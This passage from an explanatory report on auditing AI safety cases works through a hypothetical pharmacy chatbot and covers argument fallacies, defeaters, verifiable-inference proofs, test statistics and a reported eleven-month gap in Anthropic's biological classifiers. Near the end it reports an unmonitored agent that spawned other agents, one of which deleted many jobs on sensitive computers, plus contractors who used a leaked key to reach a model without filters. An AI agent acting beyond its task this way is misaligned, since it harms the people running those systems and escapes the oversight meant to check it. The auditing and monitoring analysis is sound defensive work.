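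The evidence often supports a weaker claim than the one stated. To check for this, the auditor can write beside each claim the most that its artefact would establish if it were genuine. The hazard log establishes that the developer identified the hazards listed in it. The test report establishes that the chatbot did well on the questions in the test. The configuration file establishes that somebody set up a filter, and the staff policy establishes that managers told nurses to check. The auditor then rereads the case with these weaker claims in place. All of them could be true of a chatbot that regularly harms patients, so the top claim doesn't follow from them.

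Criticism should be specific enough for the developer to act on, such as "the test leaves out 140 of the ward's drugs" rather than "insufficient argument".

### Fallacies in real safety cases

For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers separately read three published safety cases and mark every piece of reasoning they thought was faulty. The reviewers then agreed on a combined list.

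| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Fallacies on the agreed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| A Swiss store for radioactive waste in Opalinus Clay | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| One air traffic system for all of Europe's shared airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

In the vertical separation case, the most common fault was evidence that had little to do with the claim directly above it. For example, the case gave four premises for the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Three of them were only statements that someone had specified various parts of the training, which does not help a reader judge whether the design is valid.

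In the case for the whole airspace, both reviewers found a fallacy of composition, which means inferring that a system is safe because its parts are. The case included an argument that each geographic area would be safe, but it did not cover what happens when a controller in one area hands an aircraft to a controller in the next. The pharmacy example could fail in the same way. The filter might work and the nurses might be careful, but a nurse whose question keeps triggering the filter may reword it until some answer gets through.

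Only 4 of the 29 fallacies found in the vertical separation case were on both reviewers' lists. This was partly because reviewer A stopped marking one repeated fault after the first few instances. But the reviewers also found two ambiguous passages each, with none in common. An audit team should therefore have at least two people read the argument separately before they compare notes.

Three cases are too few to estimate how common fallacies are. Two of them were preliminary, and the researchers chose all three partly because people without specialist knowledge could follow them. The study assessed only the reasoning, so it does not show that any of the systems was unsafe.

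Greenwell and colleagues used these results and five general fallacy lists to compile a list of 33 fallacies to check for in safety arguments. They grouped the fallacies by the type of argument they tend to appear in, so an auditor who comes across statistics can turn to the mathematical fallacies, such as an unrepresentative sample. If the chatbot's developer wrote that many other hospitals use similar tools, the auditor would find "appeal to common practice" among the fallacious appeals.

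One entry, arguing from ignorance, applies directly to C1. It means supporting a claim by citing a lack of evidence against it, as in "we know of no other hazards". This is acceptable if the author can point to a thorough search that found no such evidence. So the auditor of C1 should ask how the developer looked for hazards, as well as what it found.

The list leaves out deliberate deception because the researchers assumed safety arguments don't contain it. An auditor can't safely assume that about a company with a product to launch.

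### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by what they attack, and C2 can illustrate all of them:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For C2, it could be a record from a trial ward in which 2 of 500 answers were dangerous.
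- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, for instance that the graders were software engineers with no training in pharmacy.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. Perhaps the test questions came from a textbook, while nurses type hurried abbreviations. The test results could then be perfectly accurate and C2 still false.

The type of defeater determines what the developer has to do. If a rebutting defeater holds up, the developer has to change the claim or the system. An undermining defeater calls for better evidence, such as new grading by pharmacists. The undercutting defeater calls for new questions, because regrading would not address it. The GSN standard warns that people can easily challenge evidence that is valid in itself when their real objection is to how the author used it. In the standard's notation, a dashed arrow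 points from a challenge to its target, and a cross marks anything the challenge defeats. The developer can challenge the challenge in turn.

A determined critic can always think of another undercutting defeater for an inductive argument, so auditors need to judge when to stop. They also need to keep defeaters, such as "the case contains no argument about outages", separate from hazards, such as "the chatbot could go offline". *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) cites a warning by the researcher Patrick Graydon that people have begun to use "defeater" for hazards and failures of the system itself, and that a general hunt for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

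In eliminative argumentation, the main method is to search for defeaters. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, proposed the underlying idea in *Eliminative Induction*. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, an author supports a claim indirectly, by identifying the reasons to doubt it and showing why they don't apply.

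C4 is the claim that nurses check the chatbot's answers before acting on them. An auditor might list three doubts: some nurses have never read the policy, they skip the check when the ward is busy, or they "check" by asking the chatbot the same question again. Training records might eliminate the first doubt. To address the second, the developer might send someone to watch nurses use 200 answers. But the observer might have come only on day shifts, and people behave differently when someone is watching, so the developer has to address those doubts too. A line of reasoning ends when its last step is too plain to doubt. Nobody has offered anything against the third doubt, so the auditor can report that C4 remains in doubt for that reason.

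Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) use the method in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* to track how confidence rises or falls with each new piece of evidence. This would suit a hospital that tried the chatbot on one ward first.

The weakness of eliminative argumentation is that the result depends on which doubts the developer thinks of. A developer who thinks of three doubts and eliminates all three can look more convincing than one who eliminates twenty-five out of thirty, although the second has probably done more to find out whether the system is safe.

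### Building a counter-case

Individual defeaters can look minor in a long list. To show how several small weaknesses could combine to cause serious harm, the auditor can build a counter-case, a structured argument that the top claim is false or that the safety case does not support it.

The auditor first brainstorms ways the top claim could fail, then picks the few most plausible and writes each one out with claims, warrants and evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* presents three counter-cases developed in roughly this way. It also recommends that team members make their own assessments before any group discussion, so that the first idea mentioned doesn't dominate.

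For the pharmacy example, a counter-case might conclude that the chatbot is more dangerous than the printed guide for patients with failing kidneys. It would need four supporting claims:

1. Nurses on this ward often ask about such patients.
2. The chatbot sometimes gives the standard adult dose without asking about kidney function.
3. The filter accepts that dose.
4. Nurses often act on the answer without checking it.

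The auditor can test these claims in much the same way as the developer's. They can check ward records to see how common such patients are, and ask the chatbot fifty new questions to get a first estimate of how often it fails to ask about kidneys. The configuration file should show whether the filter accounts for kidney function. If the chatbot asked about kidneys all fifty times, this counter-case would look weak, and the auditor should report that in the developer's favour.

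The developer bears the burden of proof, so an auditor can show that the safety case is inadequate by presenting a credible counter-case that the developer can't answer. The auditor does not have to prove the counter-case. But auditors can become attached to their own arguments as easily as developers can, so they should let the developer reply before they draw a conclusion.

### What Assurance 2.0 adds

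Assurance 2.0, a framework by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, combines these methods with a demanding standard for accepting a case. Unlike eliminative argumentation, it starts with a positive argument that the system is safe and uses defeaters to record and investigate doubts about it (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, 2024). *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes counter-cases as part of the framework's protection against confirmation bias. It also explains that no single measurement can capture confidence, so confidence has to come from three perspectives: the positive case, the negative case and the doubts that remain.

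The standard is "indefeasible" confidence, which is less than certainty but means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. To apply it, an auditor can ask whether a reasonable expert would take each doubt seriously and whether the doubt, if correct, would change the hospital's decision. If both answers are yes, the developer has to resolve the doubt. For example, nurses' questions may differ from the test questions, and the developer could resolve this by testing the chatbot on questions from the ward. A few misdated entries in the hazard log are a credible problem but probably wouldn't change the decision.

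For every defeater, the author must either refute it or accept it openly as a residual doubt, with reasons. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) takes three categories of residual doubt from Bloomfield and Rushby and adds a fourth:

| Category | What the doubt concerns | Example from the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness doubt | Whether the conclusion strictly follows | C1 to C5 could all be true and the risk still too high |
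| Evidential doubt | Whether the evidence is good enough | Two graders disagreed about some answers |
| Interior doubt | Whether a logically valid step is sound in this setting | The filter's "normal range" is for adults, but the ward sometimes takes teenagers |
| Contextual doubt (the addition) | Outside factors that the developer can't control | A supplier changes the strength of a drug |

Monitoring after deployment can help with contextual doubts, because the hospital could at least notice when a supplier changes something.

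The framework also includes "theories", which are reusable arguments for why and when a method of assurance works. For instance, a theory about testing with sampled questions might require that the sample match real use. The auditor could then check that condition without working out the justification from scratch.

The standard depends heavily on which doubts count as "credible". Engineers who have built reactors for decades have a fair idea of which doubts are worth pursuing. Experts in frontier AI disagree about which dangers are obvious and which are science fiction, so a developer could dismiss an awkward doubt by calling it far-fetched. An auditor should therefore record who judged a doubt not credible and why. Even then, few frontier AI cases are likely to meet the standard soon. That is useful to whoever has to decide, but it does little to help the developer rank one imperfect case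 above another.

### Reviewing arguments with software

Reviewing a long safety case by hand is slow and needs scarce expertise. Before language models could be used for the task, *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, gave those reasons for using software.

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers. They gave each model four assurance cases written in GSN, covering a lane management system, a pain medication pump, a messaging server and part of a self-driving car. The cases were small, with 24 to 76 elements each. Each model reviewed every case against each of Kelly's four stages, with three prompt styles and five runs of each combination, which produced 960 reviews in total.

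The study does not report accuracy, because there was no public answer key listing the faults in each case. Instead, one researcher rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and a worked example. GPT-4o did worst, averaging 3.59 when the prompt included neither. Reviews scored worse for usefulness than for the other two qualities, and even DeepSeek-R1 with the best prompt scored only about 3 for it at the criticism stage.

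The models made some errors that a careful person would avoid. They referred to elements that weren't in the case, missed claims that had no support, and raised problems with outside documents they hadn't been given. In the pump case, two different claims had the same label, and Gemini reported that neither had evidence, although one did. The models also disagreed about how good the cases were. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

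All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But an auditor would still have no answer key, and so couldn't tell how many faults a fluent review had missed.

Human experts are not an easy benchmark either. Rohlinger and colleagues used 171 defeaters that a language model had written for two industrial cases, one for adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it explained what was wrong, where, and why. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, never exceeded 0.442. For the "why" scores on cruise control, kappa was slightly below zero, although the experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters. Both gave most defeaters the top score, so chance alone would have produced about that much agreement.

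The researchers trained a classifier on defeaters that the two experts had scored alike. It reached an average F1 of 0.84 out of 1. F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it assigns a score with the share of defeaters deserving that score that it finds. The classifier predicts well what experts would say about the wording of a defeater, but an auditor can't learn from it whether the defeater points to a real flaw in the case.

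*Defeater Cards*, by Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), deals with what happens after someone finds a defeater. The researchers surveyed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good records, and designed a one-page template for recording what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developer has dealt with it. For the doubt about test questions, a card might record that a night nurse raised it, that it affects C2, and that a retest with real questions is due in March.

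The template is a tool for people, and the researchers did not test language models. They tried it on a drone and a molecular program, a system that computes with DNA, but did not measure its accuracy or run a user study. They found that several published defeaters amounted to "unless it doesn't work", and a form with fields for a cause and a place should discourage those. It won't prevent every slip, since the claim under challenge is labelled C3.2 on their own drone card but G1.2 in the accompanying text. A larger worry is what they call defeater hacking, in which a developer fills in plenty of cards about minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. An auditor can guard against this by listing doubts before reading the developer's cards.

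An audit team can safely automate most of the well-formedness stage. Once someone has entered the argument in GSN, an ordinary program can find loops, duplicate labels and unsupported claims. Language models are more useful for drafts that a person can check quickly, such as a list of the claims in forty pages of prose or fifty possible defeaters. A wrong suggestion wastes a few minutes of the auditor's time, but nobody may notice if the model misses a serious defeater, so a model's review that finds no problems is very weak evidence that there are none. The auditor should also avoid using a model from the developer whose case is under audit, since it might have the same blind spots as the system it is reviewing.

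People still have to decide which doubts are credible and which ones the hospital can accept. A model can't determine from the safety case alone whether nurses skip the check at four in the morning, so that question should go to someone who has worked nights on a ward.

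## Checking the evidence: what attached artefacts can establish

An auditor can test the argument of a safety case while taking every artefact at face value. Checking the evidence means finding out which artefacts deserve that trust. In the pharmacy example, C2 is the claim that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and a report on 3,000 test questions supports it. The auditor would want to establish seven things about that report, starting with the easiest:

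1. The report exists, and nobody has altered it.
2. It came from the people who, according to the developer, ran the test.
3. It concerns the version of the chatbot that the hospital uses.
4. Someone who repeats the test gets a similar result.
5. The graders scored the answers correctly.
6. The test measures what C2 is about, which is the danger of answers on this ward.
7. The safeguards that were on during the test are on whenever a nurse uses the chatbot.

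Software can largely carry out the first three checks. The rest take judgement, time or a visit to the ward, and they matter more to patients. A worthless test could easily pass the first three. For example, a report on 3,000 questions about paracetamol might be genuine, signed and about the right version.

### Whether the artefact is genuine

The auditor first checks that every document the case cites exists. The auditor then computes a file's hash and compares it with one recorded earlier to find out whether anyone has changed the file. If the developer sends the file and its hash on the same day, a match only shows that the file arrived intact. A hash that the hospital received before the audit began is much more useful, because a match shows that the file has not changed since then.

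The developer can also give the hospital a hash of the questions and grading instructions before running the test. The developer then can't quietly drop the questions the chatbot got wrong, because the edited file would no longer match the hash.

A digital signature helps establish where a file came from. The test lab signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone who had the lab's secret key signed this exact file. It doesn't show that the contents are true, since a lab can sign a false report.

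Signed logs can help show whether a record of events has been altered. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so editing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The developer could still rebuild the whole chain without being detected, unless an outsider regularly receives the latest hash and can compare it with the log.

Such a log would help catch selective reporting. If the developer ran the 3,000-question test four times, a chatbot right at the limit would have about an 18% chance of at least one clean run, which the developer could then submit on its own. The log would reveal the other three runs if the testing software recorded every run. But a run on a laptop that wasn't connected to the log would be missing from it, and the chain would still be unbroken.

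### Which model the test concerned

C5 is the claim that the deployed version is the tested one, and the developer supports it with a hash of the software build. This works well if the hospital runs everything on its own servers. Many chatbots instead send each question to a model hosted by a supplier. The hospital's build might then contain little more than a screen layout and the address it sends questions to, and its hash would stay the same even if the supplier replaced the model.

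Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out that a provider could route requests to a cheaper model and the replies would still read well. Users are unlikely to notice such a swap from the answers. Similarly, an outside evaluator can't confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get.

One remedy relies on trusted hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes using the confidential computing features already in modern processors and some AI chips. The chip hashes the software as it loads, signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in, and sends the result to whoever is checking. This process, called remote attestation, gives the auditor a signed artefact to check, whereas a developer's attestation is only a statement.

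To use this for C2, the developer would load the model, the test program and the 3,000 questions into the protected part of the machine. The machine would sign the results together with the hashes of everything that produced them, so the auditor could confirm that this test ran on this model and gave these answers. The supplier could repeat the procedure on the live system to show that it had loaded the same model.

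The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine, because someone who can tamper with the chip may be able to extract the key. Also, the hash identifies the test program without showing what it does. If the program skipped every tenth question, the chip would still sign its hash. So someone has to read the program's source code, build it, and check that the result has the hash the chip reported.

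Developers also have their own reasons to adopt this hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents its version as a way to protect users' data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. An auditor might therefore find the hardware already in place, but set up to keep outsiders out.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) explains how it works. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches a short proof, called a zkSNARK, to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check the proof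 without seeing the weights, and the check fails if the reply came from a different model.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. On one H100 AI chip, it proved about 110 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, while FlashProve would take about nine seconds. The proof for a 1,024-token request is nearly 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor. The provider also needs about 39 minutes to prepare each model, after which it can handle roughly 16 million requests.

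Producing the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally, according to Help Net Security. That would be impractical for a popular chatbot but not for an audit. If the pharmacy chatbot used a similar model, and every test exchange filled the 1,024 tokens, one chip could prove all 3,000 answers in about eight hours. The proofs would fill 56 gigabytes, and checking them one at a time would take about 14 hours. Proving a day's answers to the ward's 400 live questions would take about an hour.

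The limits that Infobae lists are more serious for an auditor than the cost:

- FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and the developer's standing instructions could use up much of that.
- It works only with mixture-of-experts models, which activate just part of the network for each token.
- It proves the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and chooses its words without any randomness.

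The last of these could undermine C5. Providers usually run models with some randomness and a different kind of arithmetic from the whole-number version, so the same question could get a different answer. Unless the hospital used the whole-number version on the ward, the auditor would have strong proof, but about a model slightly different from the deployed one.

The auditor would also have to trust FlashProve's own code. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol is sound. But the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so a person has to read the Lean statements to check. The fast verifier, meant for everyday use, has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with the slower Lean verifier on every test proof.

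An auditor can't yet get such proofs for a commercial chatbot. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy the system yet. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model and much longer texts, but it hasn't released its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that Attestable's announcement doesn't name the proof system, so an outsider has little to examine.

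Other methods use fewer resources but prove less. *TOPLOC*, a 2025 conference paper, proposes storing a compact fingerprint of a model's internal activity as it writes. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a request whose FlashProve proof would take 19 megabytes. In the paper's experiments, the method caught every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. The checker must also run the model, so the method suits an auditor with access to the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster but less certain method that checks only a sample of the computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a protocol that was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method in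 its comparison on a single pass through a small model, again with different guarantees.

Checking a random sample of answers seems a reasonable compromise for an audit. If a supplier secretly served a cheaper model for a tenth of its traffic, an auditor who checked 30 random answers would have about a 96% chance of catching it. If each check had only a 50% chance of detecting a swapped answer, the auditor would need to check about 60 answers for nearly the same chance.

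These aids all establish identity and integrity, but not relevance. If the chatbot recommended a lethal dose, FlashProve would produce a valid proof that the model had recommended it. The proof would cover only the model's raw answer, so the auditor could not tell from it whether the dose-range filter had then stopped that answer.

### Repeating the test

Repeating a test guards against flukes and mistakes in the original run. The auditor can put the same 3,000 questions to the chatbot again or, better, write new ones, because the developer may have used the old ones to find and fix errors. In that case, a clean result on the old questions would mostly show that the developer had fixed the errors it knew about.

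A repeat run can go worse than the original by chance, without anyone having cheated. Suppose the chatbot's true rate of dangerous answers is 0.03%, well within the limit. A run of 3,000 questions would still produce at least one dangerous answer about 59% of the time. If the auditor's 3,000 new questions produced exactly one, it would be sensible to combine the two runs, and one dangerous answer in 6,000 still supports C2. The auditor should decide to combine them before seeing the results, since otherwise they could keep adding questions until the claim passed.

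### Whether the graders were right

With no dangerous answers in 3,000, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 0.0998%. This bound is the rate, *p*, at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05. C2 is the claim that the rate is below 0.1%, so it holds by only 0.0002 percentage points.

Suppose the graders passed one answer that was dangerous. The auditor then needs the rate of dangerous answers at which a run would produce one or none only 5% of the time, which is 0.158%. The test no longer supports C2. The chatbot may still be within the limit, but the developer hasn't shown that it is.

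| What the auditor finds | 95% upper bound on the rate | Does the test support C2? |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous answers in 3,000 | 0.0998% | Yes, just |
| One dangerous answer in 3,000 | 0.158% | No |
| None in 3,000, but the graders recognise only 80% of dangerous answers | 0.125% | No |
| None in 2,000, because the chatbot declined the other 1,000 questions | 0.150% | No |
| None in 3,000, but the questions are 300 originals with ten near-copies each | Up to about 1% | No |
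| One in 6,000, after a second run with new questions | 0.079% | Yes |

Even the result in the first row depends on the method. The bounds are one-sided, which seems right for a claim that a rate is below a limit. A two-sided 95% interval for the same clean run would extend to 0.123%, and C2 would fail. The criteria should therefore specify the calculation before the test.

A common way to check grading is to re-score a random tenth of the answers. That would be nearly useless here, because if one of the 3,000 answers is mis-scored, a random 300 has only a 10% chance of including it. A re-score that finds no errors does show that the grading wasn't very poor, but even with 28 mis-scored answers, the auditor would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. If all 28 were dangerous, the rate of dangerous answers in the test would be over nine times the limit.

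If there is only one error, the auditor would have to re-score 2,850 answers to have a 95% chance of finding it, and might as well re-score them all. At a minute each, the full set would take a pharmacist 50 hours. This seems worth paying for when one answer can overturn the claim. An auditor who can't afford it should start with the answers most likely to be dangerous, such as those on drugs with a narrow safety margin, instead of choosing at random.

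The auditor can also test the graders by mixing 100 known dangerous answers into a batch. If the graders catch all 100, they probably recognise at least 97% of dangerous answers like those. Even that result is slightly too weak for C2, because dividing 0.0998% by 0.97 gives 0.103%, although combining two 95% bounds this way is a bit pessimistic. The underlying problem is that the developer chose about the smallest test that could support its claim. A test of roughly 4,750 questions could have included one dangerous answer and still passed.

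### Whether the questions resemble those on the ward

C2 is about the questions that nurses ask, so the bound calculated from the test questions applies to it only if the two sets of questions are alike.

A small mismatch between the test questions and the ward's questions can hide a failure rate above the limit. Suppose that 10% of the ward's questions involve patients with failing kidneys, but only 1% of the test questions do (30 out of 3,000). If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 2% of the questions about these patients and to no others, its rate on the ward is 0.2%, twice the limit. The test would still find no dangerous answers about 55% of the time, because 30 questions are too few to reliably reveal a 2% failure rate. C2 would then be false even if the report were genuine, concerned the right version and had flawless grading.

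To look for such mismatches, the auditor needs a sample of real questions. If the chatbot isn't in use yet, the hospital could run a trial in which nurses type their questions and a pharmacist answers them. With a few hundred questions, the auditor can compare the mix of drugs and patients with the mix in the test. The wording matters too, since nurses may leave out the patient's weight or misspell a drug so that it looks like another one.

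Where the mix differs, the auditor can ask for more questions in the neglected groups. If the system answered 150 questions about kidney patients without an error, the upper bound on its error rate for that group would fall to about 2%. That is still far above 0.1%, so supporting a claim about rare errors separately for each kind of patient would take many more questions. The hospital might do better to have a pharmacist check all answers about kidney patients.

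The comparison also goes out of date, and no artefact can establish what nurses will ask next year. The ward's questions in July may differ from those in January, and nurses may ask harder questions once they trust the chatbot.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The last check is whether a control covers all real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a serious failure in coverage. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers, programs that read exchanges with a model and block those that might help someone to make a biological weapon. Until April 2026, the classifiers checked nothing on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

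The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could stop even low-level attackers. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate fixed answers.

A single flag, meant for internal use, had turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so nothing reached the people who review such cases. Anthropic's February 2026 report, which came out while the gap was open, did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

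After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during those months. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) breaks down the 1,197 transcripts the model flagged. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen deliberate attempts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

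This is fairly reassuring, but it has the same weakness as the grading of the 3,000 answers. Staff could learn from the flagged transcripts how many alarms were false, but not how many harmful conversations Claude Sonnet 5 had missed. Random sampling would hardly help, because ten harmful exchanges among 133 million would almost never appear in a sample of a few thousand. Planting harmful conversations among the transcripts and counting how many the model flagged would work better.

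Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, explains that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so some had many chances to return. If the review judged each transcript separately, it could have missed a project spread over many short conversations.

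Most of the artefacts a developer would attach to a claim about classifiers would have looked fine throughout. The classifiers could have been configured correctly and performed well on test prompts. Their logs would have shown no sign of tampering, since nobody had tampered with them. A cryptographic proof would have confirmed that the right model was answering.

An artefact comparing two counts from separate systems would have exposed the gap: how many exchanges the models handled on each route, and how many of those the classifiers checked. For the feedback platforms, the first count would have grown to about 133 million while the second stayed at zero. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could have produced the first count. The comparison has to start from the total traffic, because an auditor who worked through the routes listed in the February report would have left out the feedback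 platforms, as the report did.

A list of everyone exempt from the classifiers would have helped too. Some exemptions are legitimate, since people who test the safeguards may need to turn them off. But a list showing 50,000 outside contractors with "internal" status should have prompted questions.

With little effort, an auditor could also have used a contractor's login to type one harmless prompt that the classifiers are designed to block, and seen that they did not block it. One prompt is enough when a control is missing from a whole route. If it were missing from only 5% of the exchanges on a route, the auditor would need about 60 prompts for a 95% chance of noticing.

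A reviewer who has only the developer's report can do none of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the report when they reviewed a different part of the August document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A reviewer with the same limited access in February would have had almost no chance of finding the gap.

The pharmacy auditor can use the same comparison for C3, the claim that every answer passes the dose-range filter. If the server sent 2,800 answers in a week and the filter processed 2,660, then 140 answers bypassed the filter. They may have gone to a training account that no patient depends on, or to a mobile app that the night staff prefer. The developer attached only the filter's configuration file, which would be the same in either case.

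Anthropic itself concluded that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist. The blogger thezvi (2026) agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and adds that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may instead have gone around them. In a second case on the same platforms, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The key gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers. That route would not have been on a list of approved ones, but its traffic would still have counted towards the total.

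Partial coverage is harder to judge than a complete gap, because it may be deliberate. Anthropic also monitors its staff's use of its models for misbehaviour by the models, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists how much of each kind of traffic the monitors read. One monitor covers 25% of the actions that could have a significant effect in the most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. At 0.2%, if a model misbehaved in 100 separate exchanges, there would be about an 18% chance that the monitor read at least one of them. Sampling at this rate can still catch misbehaviour that recurs across thousands of exchanges, so whether it is enough depends on whether the safety case claims that monitoring will catch repeated misbehaviour or single acts.

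Some use had no monitoring at all. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff found out. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

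## Claims that artefacts cannot settle

A log might have shown what Anthropic's agent meant to delete, but a developer cannot settle some claims however much it records. In the pharmacy example, these include C1, that the developer identified all hazards, and C4, that nurses check the chatbot's answers before acting on them.

A claim is an unverifiable assertion if the auditor can neither confirm nor refute it with the artefacts and access available. Some of these claims are unverifiable in principle, because nothing the auditor could obtain before the hospital decides would settle them. Others are unverifiable because the auditor lacks time, a working method, or access to material that exists. The time available depends partly on the budget. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that one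 at AAL-2 might cost $1 million or more.

The auditor should know which obstacle applies before asking for anything. If a developer offers more testing to support a claim that testing can't settle, the hospital may wait months and be no better informed.

### Six kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | Why it stays an assertion | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The developer identified all hazards (C1) | One missed hazard would refute it, but no list can show that nothing is missing | Unverifiable in principle |
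| Absence | The model has no hidden dangerous disposition | Tests cover only the situations that somebody tried | No adequate method |
| The future | The case will hold for the next version | The next version doesn't exist yet | Unverifiable in principle until it does |
| Conduct | Nurses check answers before acting (C4) | A policy records what managers asked for | Access and time for past conduct, principle for future conduct |
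| Undisclosed knowledge | The developer has disclosed every dangerous answer it knows of | Outsiders can't see what it left out | Mostly access |
| Acceptability | This much risk is tolerable | It depends on values as well as facts | Unverifiable in principle |

Although nobody can confirm C1, an auditor can estimate how many hazards the search missed. Suppose the developer's log contains 40 hazards. A second team, which hasn't seen the log, finds 30, and 24 of them are also in the log. The second team therefore found 60% of the developer's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, the total is about 50. The two teams found 46 between them, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the teams searched independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams worked from the same textbook, they would both find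 the hazards in it and miss the rest, so the estimate would be too low.

The absence of a dangerous disposition is harder to estimate, because a model may behave differently in the situations that matter. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure we can learn much from test results outside the specific settings of the test. Any dangerous disposition must depend on the model's weights, so a good enough way of reading them would settle the claim, but nobody has such a method yet. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that looking inside a model at least gives more confidence than studying its inputs and outputs alone.

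Auditors will be able to check a claim about a system's next version once that version exists, but that is too late for today's decision. Waiting won't help with claims about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

For C4, the auditor may be able to check past conduct. If the hospital's electronic drug guide logs each lookup, the auditor can count how often a nurse opened it between the chatbot's answer and the dose. But the auditor can't tell from that count what the nurses will do next winter, when the ward is short of staff.

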